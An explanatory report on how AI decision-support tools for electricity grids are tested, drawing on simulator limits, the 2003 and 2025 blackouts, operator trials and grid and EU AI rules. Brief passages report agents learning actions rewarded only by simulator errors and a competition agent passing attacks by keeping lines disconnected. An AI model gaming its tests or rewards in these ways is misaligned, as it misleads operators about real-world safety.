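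In a hypothetical region, the rules require plants to stay connected up to 440 kilovolts, and the simulator assumes that they all do. But plant A actually disconnects at 430 kilovolts and plant B at 435, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 6 kilovolts. If a disturbance raises the voltage to 428 kilovolts, no plant disconnects in either the simulator or the grid, so the simulated and measured voltage curves would match perfectly even across a hundred such disturbances.

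Then a disturbance raises the voltage to 431 kilovolts. The simulator shows the voltage staying at 431. On the real grid, plant A trips and the voltage rises to 437, plant B trips and it rises to 443, and the remaining plants disconnect, causing a blackout. The simulator misses this blackout, although it matched the grid perfectly for a disturbance 3 kilovolts smaller.

A simulator's time steps can also be too long to represent the failure. The Iberian blackout took 84 seconds from the first rise in voltage to the collapse, which would fit inside a single five-minute step in Grid2Op. An agent's score in Grid2Op therefore doesn't measure how it would perform in such a cascade, however many simulated weeks it completes.

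### Testing a tool in several simulators

Running more simulations does not correct an error in the simulator. If its relay settings are wrong, an agent that prevents a blackout in 95 percent of simulated emergencies might do so in only 60 percent of real ones.

Training can make the problem worse, because an agent also learns actions that earn a reward only through a modelling error. In a simulator that represents oscillations but has no overvoltage relays, reconnecting lines would seem to calm an oscillation with no drawback. An agent trained there might learn to recommend reconnecting lines whenever an oscillation began, even when the voltage was already high.

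Developers can partly protect against this by testing the tool in several simulators that all fit the recordings but make different assumptions about what the recordings don't show. In the region above, engineers who did not know the relay settings could build three versions that all match the hundred ordinary disturbances. In the first, every plant disconnects at 440 kilovolts. In the second, one plant disconnects at 435 instead, and in the third, one disconnects at 430 and another at 435. If the tool recommends reconnecting a line, which raises the voltage from 426 to 432, the grid survives in the first two versions and blacks out in the third.

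Nobody has estimated how likely each version is, so these results don't mean the action has a two-thirds probability of being safe. The disagreement is still useful because it shows that the outcome depends on whether any plant disconnects below 432 kilovolts. Engineers can inspect the relays and discard the versions that are wrong. Until then, a cautious utility would judge the tool by its worst result among the versions that still fit the evidence. Developers who train the tool in several simulators should keep at least one out of training for the final test.

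Albustami and Taha apply a related idea to overvoltage cascades. Their method uses physical equations rather than machine learning to calculate the voltage at each relay in the short time before it could trip. It uses a range of possible values for any missing setting or measurement, and identifies plants whose data are too poor to support a conclusion. In tests on four standard grids and a 2,000-bus system, it flagged every event that caused a further trip in that period, and no plant it classified as safe then tripped. However, the tests compared the method with more detailed simulations, and the largest test grid reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout but is not a model of the Iberian grid. The results therefore do not show that the method would have given a timely warning in Spain.

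Several simulators can also share an error. ENTSO-E's *Public Consultation Feedback Report* (2026) calls standardised models an important part of validation and a basis for independent research. Common models make results easier to compare, but if every research group tests its tools on one standard model, its errors will affect all their results. The western utilities had a shared standard model in 1996. Groups that vary only the demand and the line failures in such a model would still miss a blocked governor, so they also need to vary its controls, relay settings and representation of customers' equipment. Even then, they can vary only what someone has thought to include. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), no blackout in continental Europe's grid before 2025 had involved a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage.

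## Operators working with mistaken or failed tools

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario after software failed in two control rooms. At FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, the alarms stopped working, and the operators did not notice for almost an hour and a half. At MISO, the reliability coordinator overseeing FirstEnergy's grid, the program needed for the N-1 check was out of use for most of the afternoon. None of this software used machine learning, but operators can misjudge or overlook a failed machine-learning tool in the same ways.

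### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms

The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), gives the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving reliable results |
| Just after 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy has no record of it |
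| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines trips |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again, and FirstEnergy's operator replies that there have been no alarms |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the IT staff that the computers are not updating |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully working again |
| 16:06 | A fourth line trips, and the cascade begins |

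FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed and passed the stalled program to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The system paged IT staff automatically, and they restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

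MISO's trouble began with its state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent estimate of voltages and flows. The N-1 check starts from that estimate. At 12:15 the estimator's results no longer matched the measurements because it still treated a disconnected line as in service. An analyst turned off the automatic five-minute runs while looking for the cause and corrected the error by 13:00, but forgot to turn the runs back on and went to lunch. By the time MISO discovered this, at about 14:40, another line had tripped without being recorded in the estimator. A MISO operator then wrongly told the engineer working on the problem that this line was in service. The N-1 check did not work again until 15:41.

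With correct information, FirstEnergy's operators would have known at 15:05 that their grid could no longer withstand certain single failures. NERC's rules gave them 30 minutes to restore that margin, and the second line tripped after 26. Better information would not necessarily have saved the three lines, since each hit an overgrown tree while carrying less than its rated limit. But the investigators' simulations showed that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, would have cut the flow on the fourth line from 120 to 101 percent of its rating. They concluded that this could have averted the blackout, but warned that by 15:46 it might have been too late.

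FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding that would have acted in time, and could disconnect only a few customers remotely. Working alarms would have given its operators an hour to decide and send out staff. Instead, they had 24 minutes from the first report that the computers were not updating.

### Three kinds of error

*Over-reliance* means accepting a tool's advice when it is wrong. MISO used a monitoring tool to predict overloads on selected groups of lines. After 15:05 the tool still modeled the first FirstEnergy line as in service, so it predicted no overload if the second line failed. MISO's computers had received the signal that the first line's breakers had opened, but the display did not link the breakers to the line, and the operators missed the signal.

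*Under-reliance* means ignoring correct advice. FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis program, which was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it. The program had caused problems since it was installed in 1995, and staff ran it by hand when they had doubts about the grid. The operators also dismissed correct warnings they received by phone because their screens showed no problem.

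The third error is not noticing that a tool has stopped working. An alarm system is normally silent when all is well, so FirstEnergy's operators took the missing alarms as evidence against what AEP told them. A learned risk predictor could mislead operators in a similar way if its weather feed froze and it kept labeling each new day from old data.

Teaching operators to question a tool more often should reduce over-reliance but may also lead them to reject more good advice. This training doesn't help if they don't know that the tool has stopped. An automatic check can alert them, but FirstEnergy's alarm system had none. Such a check needs to test the whole chain, for example by sending a harmless test event every few minutes and confirming that an alarm appears on the operator's screen. The diagnostics at 15:08 passed, but they checked only whether the programs were running.

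### Why rare events make these errors likelier

Operators who have used a reliable tool for years have good reason to trust it but little practice in catching its errors. Suppose a tool gives 20 recommendations per shift, and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. An operator who works 180 shifts a year will encounter such an error about once every three years. If the errors are concentrated in extreme weather, as they may be for a machine-learning tool, the operator may never have seen one before an extreme event in which several occur at once.

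Operators may still trust a tool after it has failed, however. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one employee who had worked as an operator told investigators that this was not unusual. Yet the operators did not suspect a failure that afternoon, and they had no routine for checking whether the alarms worked, despite the earlier failures.

Rare events also make good advice look implausible. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange 350 megawatts of relief for an overloaded line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the staff tried to confirm why this one was so large. The line tripped before they could act. The investigators found that the relief would have made little difference, but the same doubts could delay an operator whose tool correctly recommends shedding 1,500 megawatts.

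Operators can also lose skills or never develop them. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, with no simulator training, and had never been through a major disturbance. They also rarely shared what callers had told them. Some worked across the hall from one another, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

Finally, operators have less time to check advice during an emergency. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked operators at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT to think aloud as they worked. As real time approached, forecasts became more certain but time pressure rose. Operators could compare several plans a day ahead, but they needed one plan immediately after an unexpected outage. This was a design study, so it did not measure how many mistakes they made under pressure.

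### What operator trials have measured

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared work with and without an AI tool in PNNL's simulated control room. The tool, an early prototype called ACAT, used a neural network to recommend ways to prevent the overloads that a contingency would cause. The only participant, a power system research engineer with control-room experience, worked through six scenarios, once with ACAT and once without, in trials of about ten minutes.

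The team recorded completion times, the number of actions, heart rate variability (which tends to fall as mental workload rises) and answers to a trust questionnaire. The engineer was slightly faster without ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant. Workload seemed to rise slightly earlier with ACAT. In five of the six scenarios, the engineer trusted ACAT less than the written procedures, and often disregarded its recommendations. Some recommendations conflicted with normal operating practice, and ACAT referred to substations by number, although operators know them by name.

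The published results do not separate good recommendations from bad ones, so what looks like under-reliance may have been the engineer correctly ignoring bad advice. With one participant, the trial could find flaws in the tool but could not show how operators in general would use it. Wenskovitch and colleagues presented the trial as a demonstration of the method and planned a larger study.

A second evaluation, funded by AI4REALNET, took place in TenneT's real control room. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied GridOptions, which suggests several ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. All eight senior operators who used the tool worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the hours with overloads and opening the drawing of a substation. Four completed every task without help, and the other four needed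 some. The average score was 90 out of 100.

Three of the operators then used the tool more freely and gave it a usability score of 91.7 out of 100 and a workload score of zero, which suggests that the tasks were far easier than an emergency. All eight had answered questions about trust, and their scores averaged 69.2. The task score measured whether operators could use the screens, and the study did not compare working with the tool to working without it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test poor AI advice or a stressful situation.

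GridOptions shows operators evidence for and against several options instead of giving them one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues state in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that this mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance. The claim is plausible because operators can compare the options, but if every option rests on the same faulty forecast, comparing them will not reveal the fault. The TenneT trial provides no evidence for or against the claim.

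Other work is at an earlier stage. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET has written protocols for measuring operators' trust, workload and experience. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* describes a project that built AI assistants for operators and transferred technology to RTE and others. AZoM's 2026 account of PNNL's work with Amazon Web Services reports no participants or results.

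No published trial appears to have given grid operators wrong AI advice in an extreme emergency. The nearest evidence comes from control-room research on trust. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants who trusted an AI assistant more also tended to react faster. Reacting faster helps when the advice is right, but it leaves operators less time to notice when the advice is wrong.

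### Does a human in charge make errors tolerable?

In its 2024 advice on AI in real-time operations, NERC says operators should train with the tools on high-fidelity simulators, which closely reproduce the control room and the behaviour of the grid, and should keep the final say over what the tools recommend. Simulator training addresses a clear weakness exposed by the 2003 blackout. However, a simulator in which the AI tool always works will mostly teach operators to rely on it, so the training also has to include wrong recommendations, frozen data and missing alarms.

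*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests switching actions in less than three seconds. The operator makes the final decision, to "preserve human control and accountability". The speed could help by leaving more time to check the suggestions.

Operators can use their authority only if they know there is a decision to make. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load, and NERC's policies made them responsible for doing so when necessary, but they did not act because they did not understand the state of their grid. They also could not have corrected the fault in MISO's monitoring tool, which was in another organisation's control room.

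The claim also assumes that operators catch errors as well in a storm as on an ordinary day. Suppose a tool is normally wrong in 1 of 100 recommendations and operators catch nine in ten errors. Then 1 in 1,000 recommendations leads to a bad action. In a severe storm, the tool might be wrong in 30 of 100 recommendations, and operators with less time might catch only half of the errors. Then 15 in 100 recommendations lead to a bad action, 150 times the ordinary rate. If the same operators would choose badly in 10 in 100 cases without the tool, the tool has made bad actions more common in the storm, even if they follow all its good advice.

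These numbers are invented, but they show why experience on ordinary days cannot settle the question. Human review is most convincing when operators have hours and an independent way to check the advice. An operator can run a plan for tomorrow through a conventional simulation, but one who has two minutes to stop a cascade may have only the tool's own display. An agent that warns of its own failure, as in the competition that Marot and colleagues ran, helps only if the warning comes early enough.

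### A trial of operators and tool together

A useful trial would use a high-fidelity simulator and test full control-room crews, since poor communication between operators contributed to the 2003 blackout. Each crew would face an emergency without the tool, with correct advice from it, or with deliberately wrong advice. Some emergencies would be familiar, such as the loss of a large power plant, and others unfamiliar, such as a cascade driven by rising voltage. In other runs, the tool would freeze without warning, and researchers would record how long the crew took to notice.

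The wrong advice has to be believable. Developers could take it from errors the tool makes on withheld storms or on cases found by searching for failures. One candidate is advice to reconnect lines during an oscillation when the voltage is already high.

*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) tested ways of displaying AI suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong. In every eight trials, a simulated AI suggested the best target five times, a weaker one twice and the worst one once, in random order. Participants did not learn how accurate the AI was. In a control room, so many errors would soon make a crew suspicious. Crews should work several routine shifts with good advice before the first planted error, so that they build the trust they would have in service.

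Crews should also never face the same emergency twice. In PNNL's trial, the engineer became faster partly by getting to know the simulated grid. Organisers can prepare several emergencies of similar difficulty and assign them to the conditions at random.

The trial should mainly measure how much load customers lose and how long equipment stays outside its limits in the simulated grid. PNNL's *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) offers two further scores. One adds up how far each component is outside its limits, and the other measures how much the operator changed the grid to solve the problem. The trial should also count how often crews accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Trust and workload questionnaires can help explain these results but cannot replace them.

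Expert instructors could judge decisions that these numbers don't capture, preferably without knowing whether the tool's advice was right. Air traffic control provides a model. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an assessment in which expert instructors help evaluate AI agents, using a regulator-certified, simulator-based curriculum for trainee controllers.

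Suppose such a trial gave these average losses of load:

| Emergency | No tool | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 MW | 30 MW | 80 MW | 40% |
| Unfamiliar | 300 MW | 200 MW | 700 MW | 20% |

The last column is the error rate at which the tool stops being useful. If *N*, *C* and *W* are the losses with no tool, correct advice and wrong advice, it is

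(N − C) / (W − C)

In the unfamiliar emergency, this is 100/500, or 20 percent. The trial cannot measure how often the tool is wrong in such emergencies, because the organisers chose when to plant errors. That estimate has to come from withheld storms, simulations and failure searches. If the error rate is 30 percent, operators would do better to switch the tool off in unfamiliar emergencies, even though it helps in familiar ones.

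The hardest part would be finding enough crews. Once a crew has noticed a serious error by the tool, it will probably be more careful, so each crew provides only one clean test of its response to wrong advice. If eight crews all rejected the advice, the true rate of accepting it could still be as high as 31 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 crews, all rejecting the advice. TenneT had only eight senior operators using GridOptions, so several grid companies would have to run the trial together.

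## What grid and AI rules require

A trial with 59 control-room crews would be slow and expensive, and neither North America's grid standards nor the European Union's AI law requires one. Of the grid standards, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1) deals most directly with extreme conditions. It specifies how many events planners must study, how severe the events must be, and what counts as failure. But it requires tests of the grid, not of the software that advises operators.

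### How planners choose the heat and cold events

In 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write the standard. NERC's board adopted it on 10 December 2024, and FERC approved it on 20 February 2025, according to NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025). DTN, a weather-information company, reports in *Extreme Weather Rules Reshape Utility Planning* that enforcement began in April 2026 and that more requirements will take effect over the next several years.

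The standard applies to planning coordinators and transmission planners, who study what the grid will need in future years. They must complete an assessment at least once every five calendar years. The standard divides the North American grids into 20 zones, and the coordinators in each zone must agree on one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event. They must consider at least 40 years of temperature data, ending no more than five years before they choose the events. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme in the zone, ranked by the three-day average of daily maximum temperatures for heat or daily minimums for cold.

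This permits events of widely varying severity. If the 20 coldest periods in a 40-year record came from 20 separate cold spells, the mildest permitted event would occur about every two years. But a long cold spell contains several overlapping three-day periods, and the standard does not specify whether each counts separately. If the 20 periods came from only eight spells, the mildest permitted event would occur about every five years. Even the worst event on record may not be very rare, since 40 years of data have a 67 percent chance of containing no 1-in-100-year event.

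Planners who chose their events in mid-2026 could use data that ended in mid-2021, which would include Winter Storm Uri but not Elliott or Fern.

The ranking also uses only temperature, so it ignores ice and wind, and the three-day average hides sudden drops. Nights at −2, −20 and −8°C average −10°C, which ranks as milder than three nights at −11°C. The rapid drop in temperature was probably one reason operators underestimated demand during Elliott.

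### What planners must study and fix

For each event, planners model a future grid, adjusting demand, generation, transmission and transfers between areas for the temperature. They also prepare a sensitivity case, in which they change at least one of generation, demand and transfers. They then simulate both steady power flows and the grid's stability after a fault, using the contingencies they expect to be most severe. The response to a failure depends on what the grid had lost:

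| Equipment lost | Required response if the benchmark case fails |
|---|---|
| None | A corrective action plan, with load shedding only as an interim measure |
| One generator, line, transformer or similar component | A corrective action plan, which may include load shedding if planners document the alternatives |
| Two adjacent lines on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | If a cascade, instability or uncontrolled separation could follow, planners evaluate and document possible actions |

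In the sensitivity cases, planners only have to evaluate and document possible actions, even if the grid could collapse with all its equipment in service.

The worst required contingency on the alternating-current grid is therefore the loss of two lines. A severe storm can disable many more, along with dozens of power plants. Planners can include mass plant failures in their assumptions about available generation, but the standard sets no minimum share of plants that they must assume will fail. A planner who assumed that 10 percent would fail could probably comply without testing a night like the one PJM faced during Winter Storm Elliott, when 24 percent failed.

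### A test of the grid, not of its software

The standard doesn't cover the software that forecasts demand, issues warnings or recommends actions in a control room. Planners supply the demand figures, so the grid can pass even if the operators' forecasting tool would fail under the same conditions. For example, a tool trained only on milder days could predict far too little demand. Operators who relied on it would then schedule too few power plants, even though the grid could have served everyone.

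MOD-033-3 requires planners to compare their grid models with measurements, but it does not cover this error either. TPL-008-1 sets no accuracy requirement for forecasts, although FERC called for better load forecasting after the 2026 winter storms.

Developers could still test their tools on the planners' heat and cold events. These events come from recorded temperatures, so developers could withhold those days from a tool's training data. Planners must also provide the assessment results within 60 days to other organisations that request them and have a reliability-related need. But the standard does not require anyone to use these results to test software.

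### When the EU AI Act covers a grid tool

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and imposes detailed duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. In electricity supply, these are systems intended as "safety components" in its management and operation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* redefined the term in July 2026. The term now covers components whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for purposes such as optimisation or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

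McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines add a condition about who uses the system. The system is high-risk only if the organisation using it has official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for electricity grids:

| AI system | High-risk? |
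|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | No |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Warns the control room of possible outages, as one of several precautions | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to reconcile. A control-room tool that supports decisions about grid stability usually does so by showing anomalies to an operator, who checks them.

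The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It notes that if the tool wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created", but a missed warning can be much more harmful than a false alarm, as it was at FirstEnergy in 2003. The Commission's better argument is that the tool is only one of several precautions and is not essential for safe operation. That holds if the other precautions work independently of the tool and operators keep using them.

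In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission accepts that a malfunction in imbalance forecasting can affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link to harm. Someone could argue the opposite under the amended definition, because a bad forecast on a freezing night can contribute to load shedding, and people can die when the heating goes off. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

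If the draft examples stand, most tools like PJM's demand forecaster and MISO's risk predictor would fall outside Europe's high-risk category. A tool that assesses whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, like the one tested on Slovenian data, would more plausibly count as high-risk.

### What the Act demands of high-risk tools

Article 9 of the Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 15, the system must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings. Its instructions must state how accurate it is.

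Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. These duties address some of the problems that appeared in 2003, but Article 14 sets no limit on the share of wrong recommendations that operators may accept in a trial.

The Act therefore requires developers to have a threshold but does not specify one for either rare or ordinary conditions. A developer might choose a monthly average error of less than 3 percent in forecasts of peak demand. PJM's forecasts would have met that threshold in December 2022, despite the two large errors during Elliott. A regulator could object that a monthly average does not suit a tool meant for storms, but could not cite a number in the Act to support the objection.

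The 2026 amendments also postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards meant to help developers comply were late. The duties now apply to high-risk systems in electricity supply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI safety components in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in service before the December 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption does not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. The answer could determine whether the Act ever applies to a demand forecaster that qualifies as high-risk, because developers may retrain such a model many times without redesigning it.

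### Guidance from security agencies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. It covers several of the failures seen in grid tools, warning that models can become less accurate when new data differ from their training data, that false alarms can distract operators, and that staff can lose the skills they would need if a tool failed. It also notes that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in the data.

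The agencies advise owners to first consider whether an established method already meets their needs. They also advise owners to train staff to check AI output against other sensors, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Vendors are advised to tell customers if they find signs that a product can give improper advice. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. CAISO's outage assistant does not clearly conflict with this advice, because operators make the final decision. Its use would conflict if operators began approving its recommendations without checking them.

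CISA illustrates the process with a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and limits the tool's data collection to 80 percent of network bandwidth. But it requires only that failure detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". Engineers could easily check the bandwidth limit, but without a number for false alarms, they could disagree about whether one a month was rare.

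The agencies also refer owners to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. NERC's 2024 guidance on AI in real-time operations is not an enforceable standard either.

### New York asks utilities what they use

State regulators are at an earlier stage. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. Utilities had 60 days to file the first inventory and must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Officials described the order as one of the first of its kind in the United States.

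The order opens an inquiry and contains no findings about how well any tool works, although a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The commission lists "functional brittleness" among its concerns, along with fabricated output, configuration errors and cyberattacks. It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted governance frameworks and use the information to decide what further rules it needs.

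An inventory is a sensible start because regulators cannot assess tools they do not know about. But a utility could file a complete inventory and well-written policies without testing its outage predictor on a storm left out of the training data. The commission could learn more by asking for each tool's largest errors and the conditions in which they occurred.

Connecticut may conduct a similar review. In October 2026, its attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for one that would cover each AI system, its level of human oversight and the rules for its use. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office knows utilities in the state have used AI, but that the extent is not public.

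### The case for specific thresholds

The AI Act requires testing but doesn't specify how many extreme events the test must include, how severe they must be, or how often the tool may fail. New York's order does not yet require testing. For the grid, TPL-008-1 loosely specifies the number and severity of extreme events. Instead of a permitted failure rate, it sets conditions that the simulated grid must meet.

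One argument for specific software thresholds is that a weak tool can easily pass a vague test. MISO's risk predictor was 92 percent accurate in fall 2025 but detected none of the six high-risk days. A developer could present 92 percent as an appropriate level of accuracy, but the tool would have failed a rule that required a minimum detection rate on high-risk days.

A common threshold also makes tools comparable. If one vendor tests on three mild winters and another on Elliott, a utility cannot tell from their error rates which tool is better, and the vendor with the harder test may lose the sale. A rule that specified the test events would remove the advantage of choosing easy ones and give utilities a reason to archive the weather forecasts needed for a fair replay.

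### The case against them

The main objection to a numerical limit on failure rates is statistical. If a regulator set the limit at 1 percent and required evidence from real events, developers would need about 300 severe storms without a failure, which would in effect ban every tool. Developers could easily run 300 simulated storms instead, but the result would then depend on the simulator. If the simulator used the wrong relay setting, the failure rate could be precise but incorrect.

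Developers may also design a tool to pass the test. The agent that Krame Kadurha and colleagues built for an L2RPN competition avoided most simulated attacks by keeping certain lines disconnected, which would not protect a grid from an ice storm. Official test storms would similarly encourage developers to tailor their tools to those storms. The weather records for Elliott are public, so a regulator would have to inspect the training data and how developers chose the tool's settings to confirm that they had not used those records.

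Passing a test can also create false confidence. Red Eléctrica said that all its studies had found the Spanish grid within its security criteria before the 2025 blackout. A single limit on failure rates would not suit every tool, because a missed warning that leads to extra fuel use is far less serious than one that leads to load shedding.

These objections are much stronger against requiring a fixed failure rate than against requiring a fixed test. Suppose a rule required developers to replay ten withheld storms, publish every result and explain any dangerous miss. If the storms are independent, a tool that fails in 1 percent of such storms would have a 90 percent chance of passing all ten, and one that fails in 20 percent would have an 11 percent chance. The test could not establish that the first tool's failure rate is as low as 1 percent, but it would expose most tools that fail as often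 as the second.

Regulators could also compare each tool with the method it would replace, using the same ten storms. A tool that failed in two of them would look unacceptable against a 1 percent limit, but if the existing method had failed in five, rejecting the tool could leave operators worse off. A difference of three failures in ten storms could still be due to chance, so regulators would also have to look at the individual failures.
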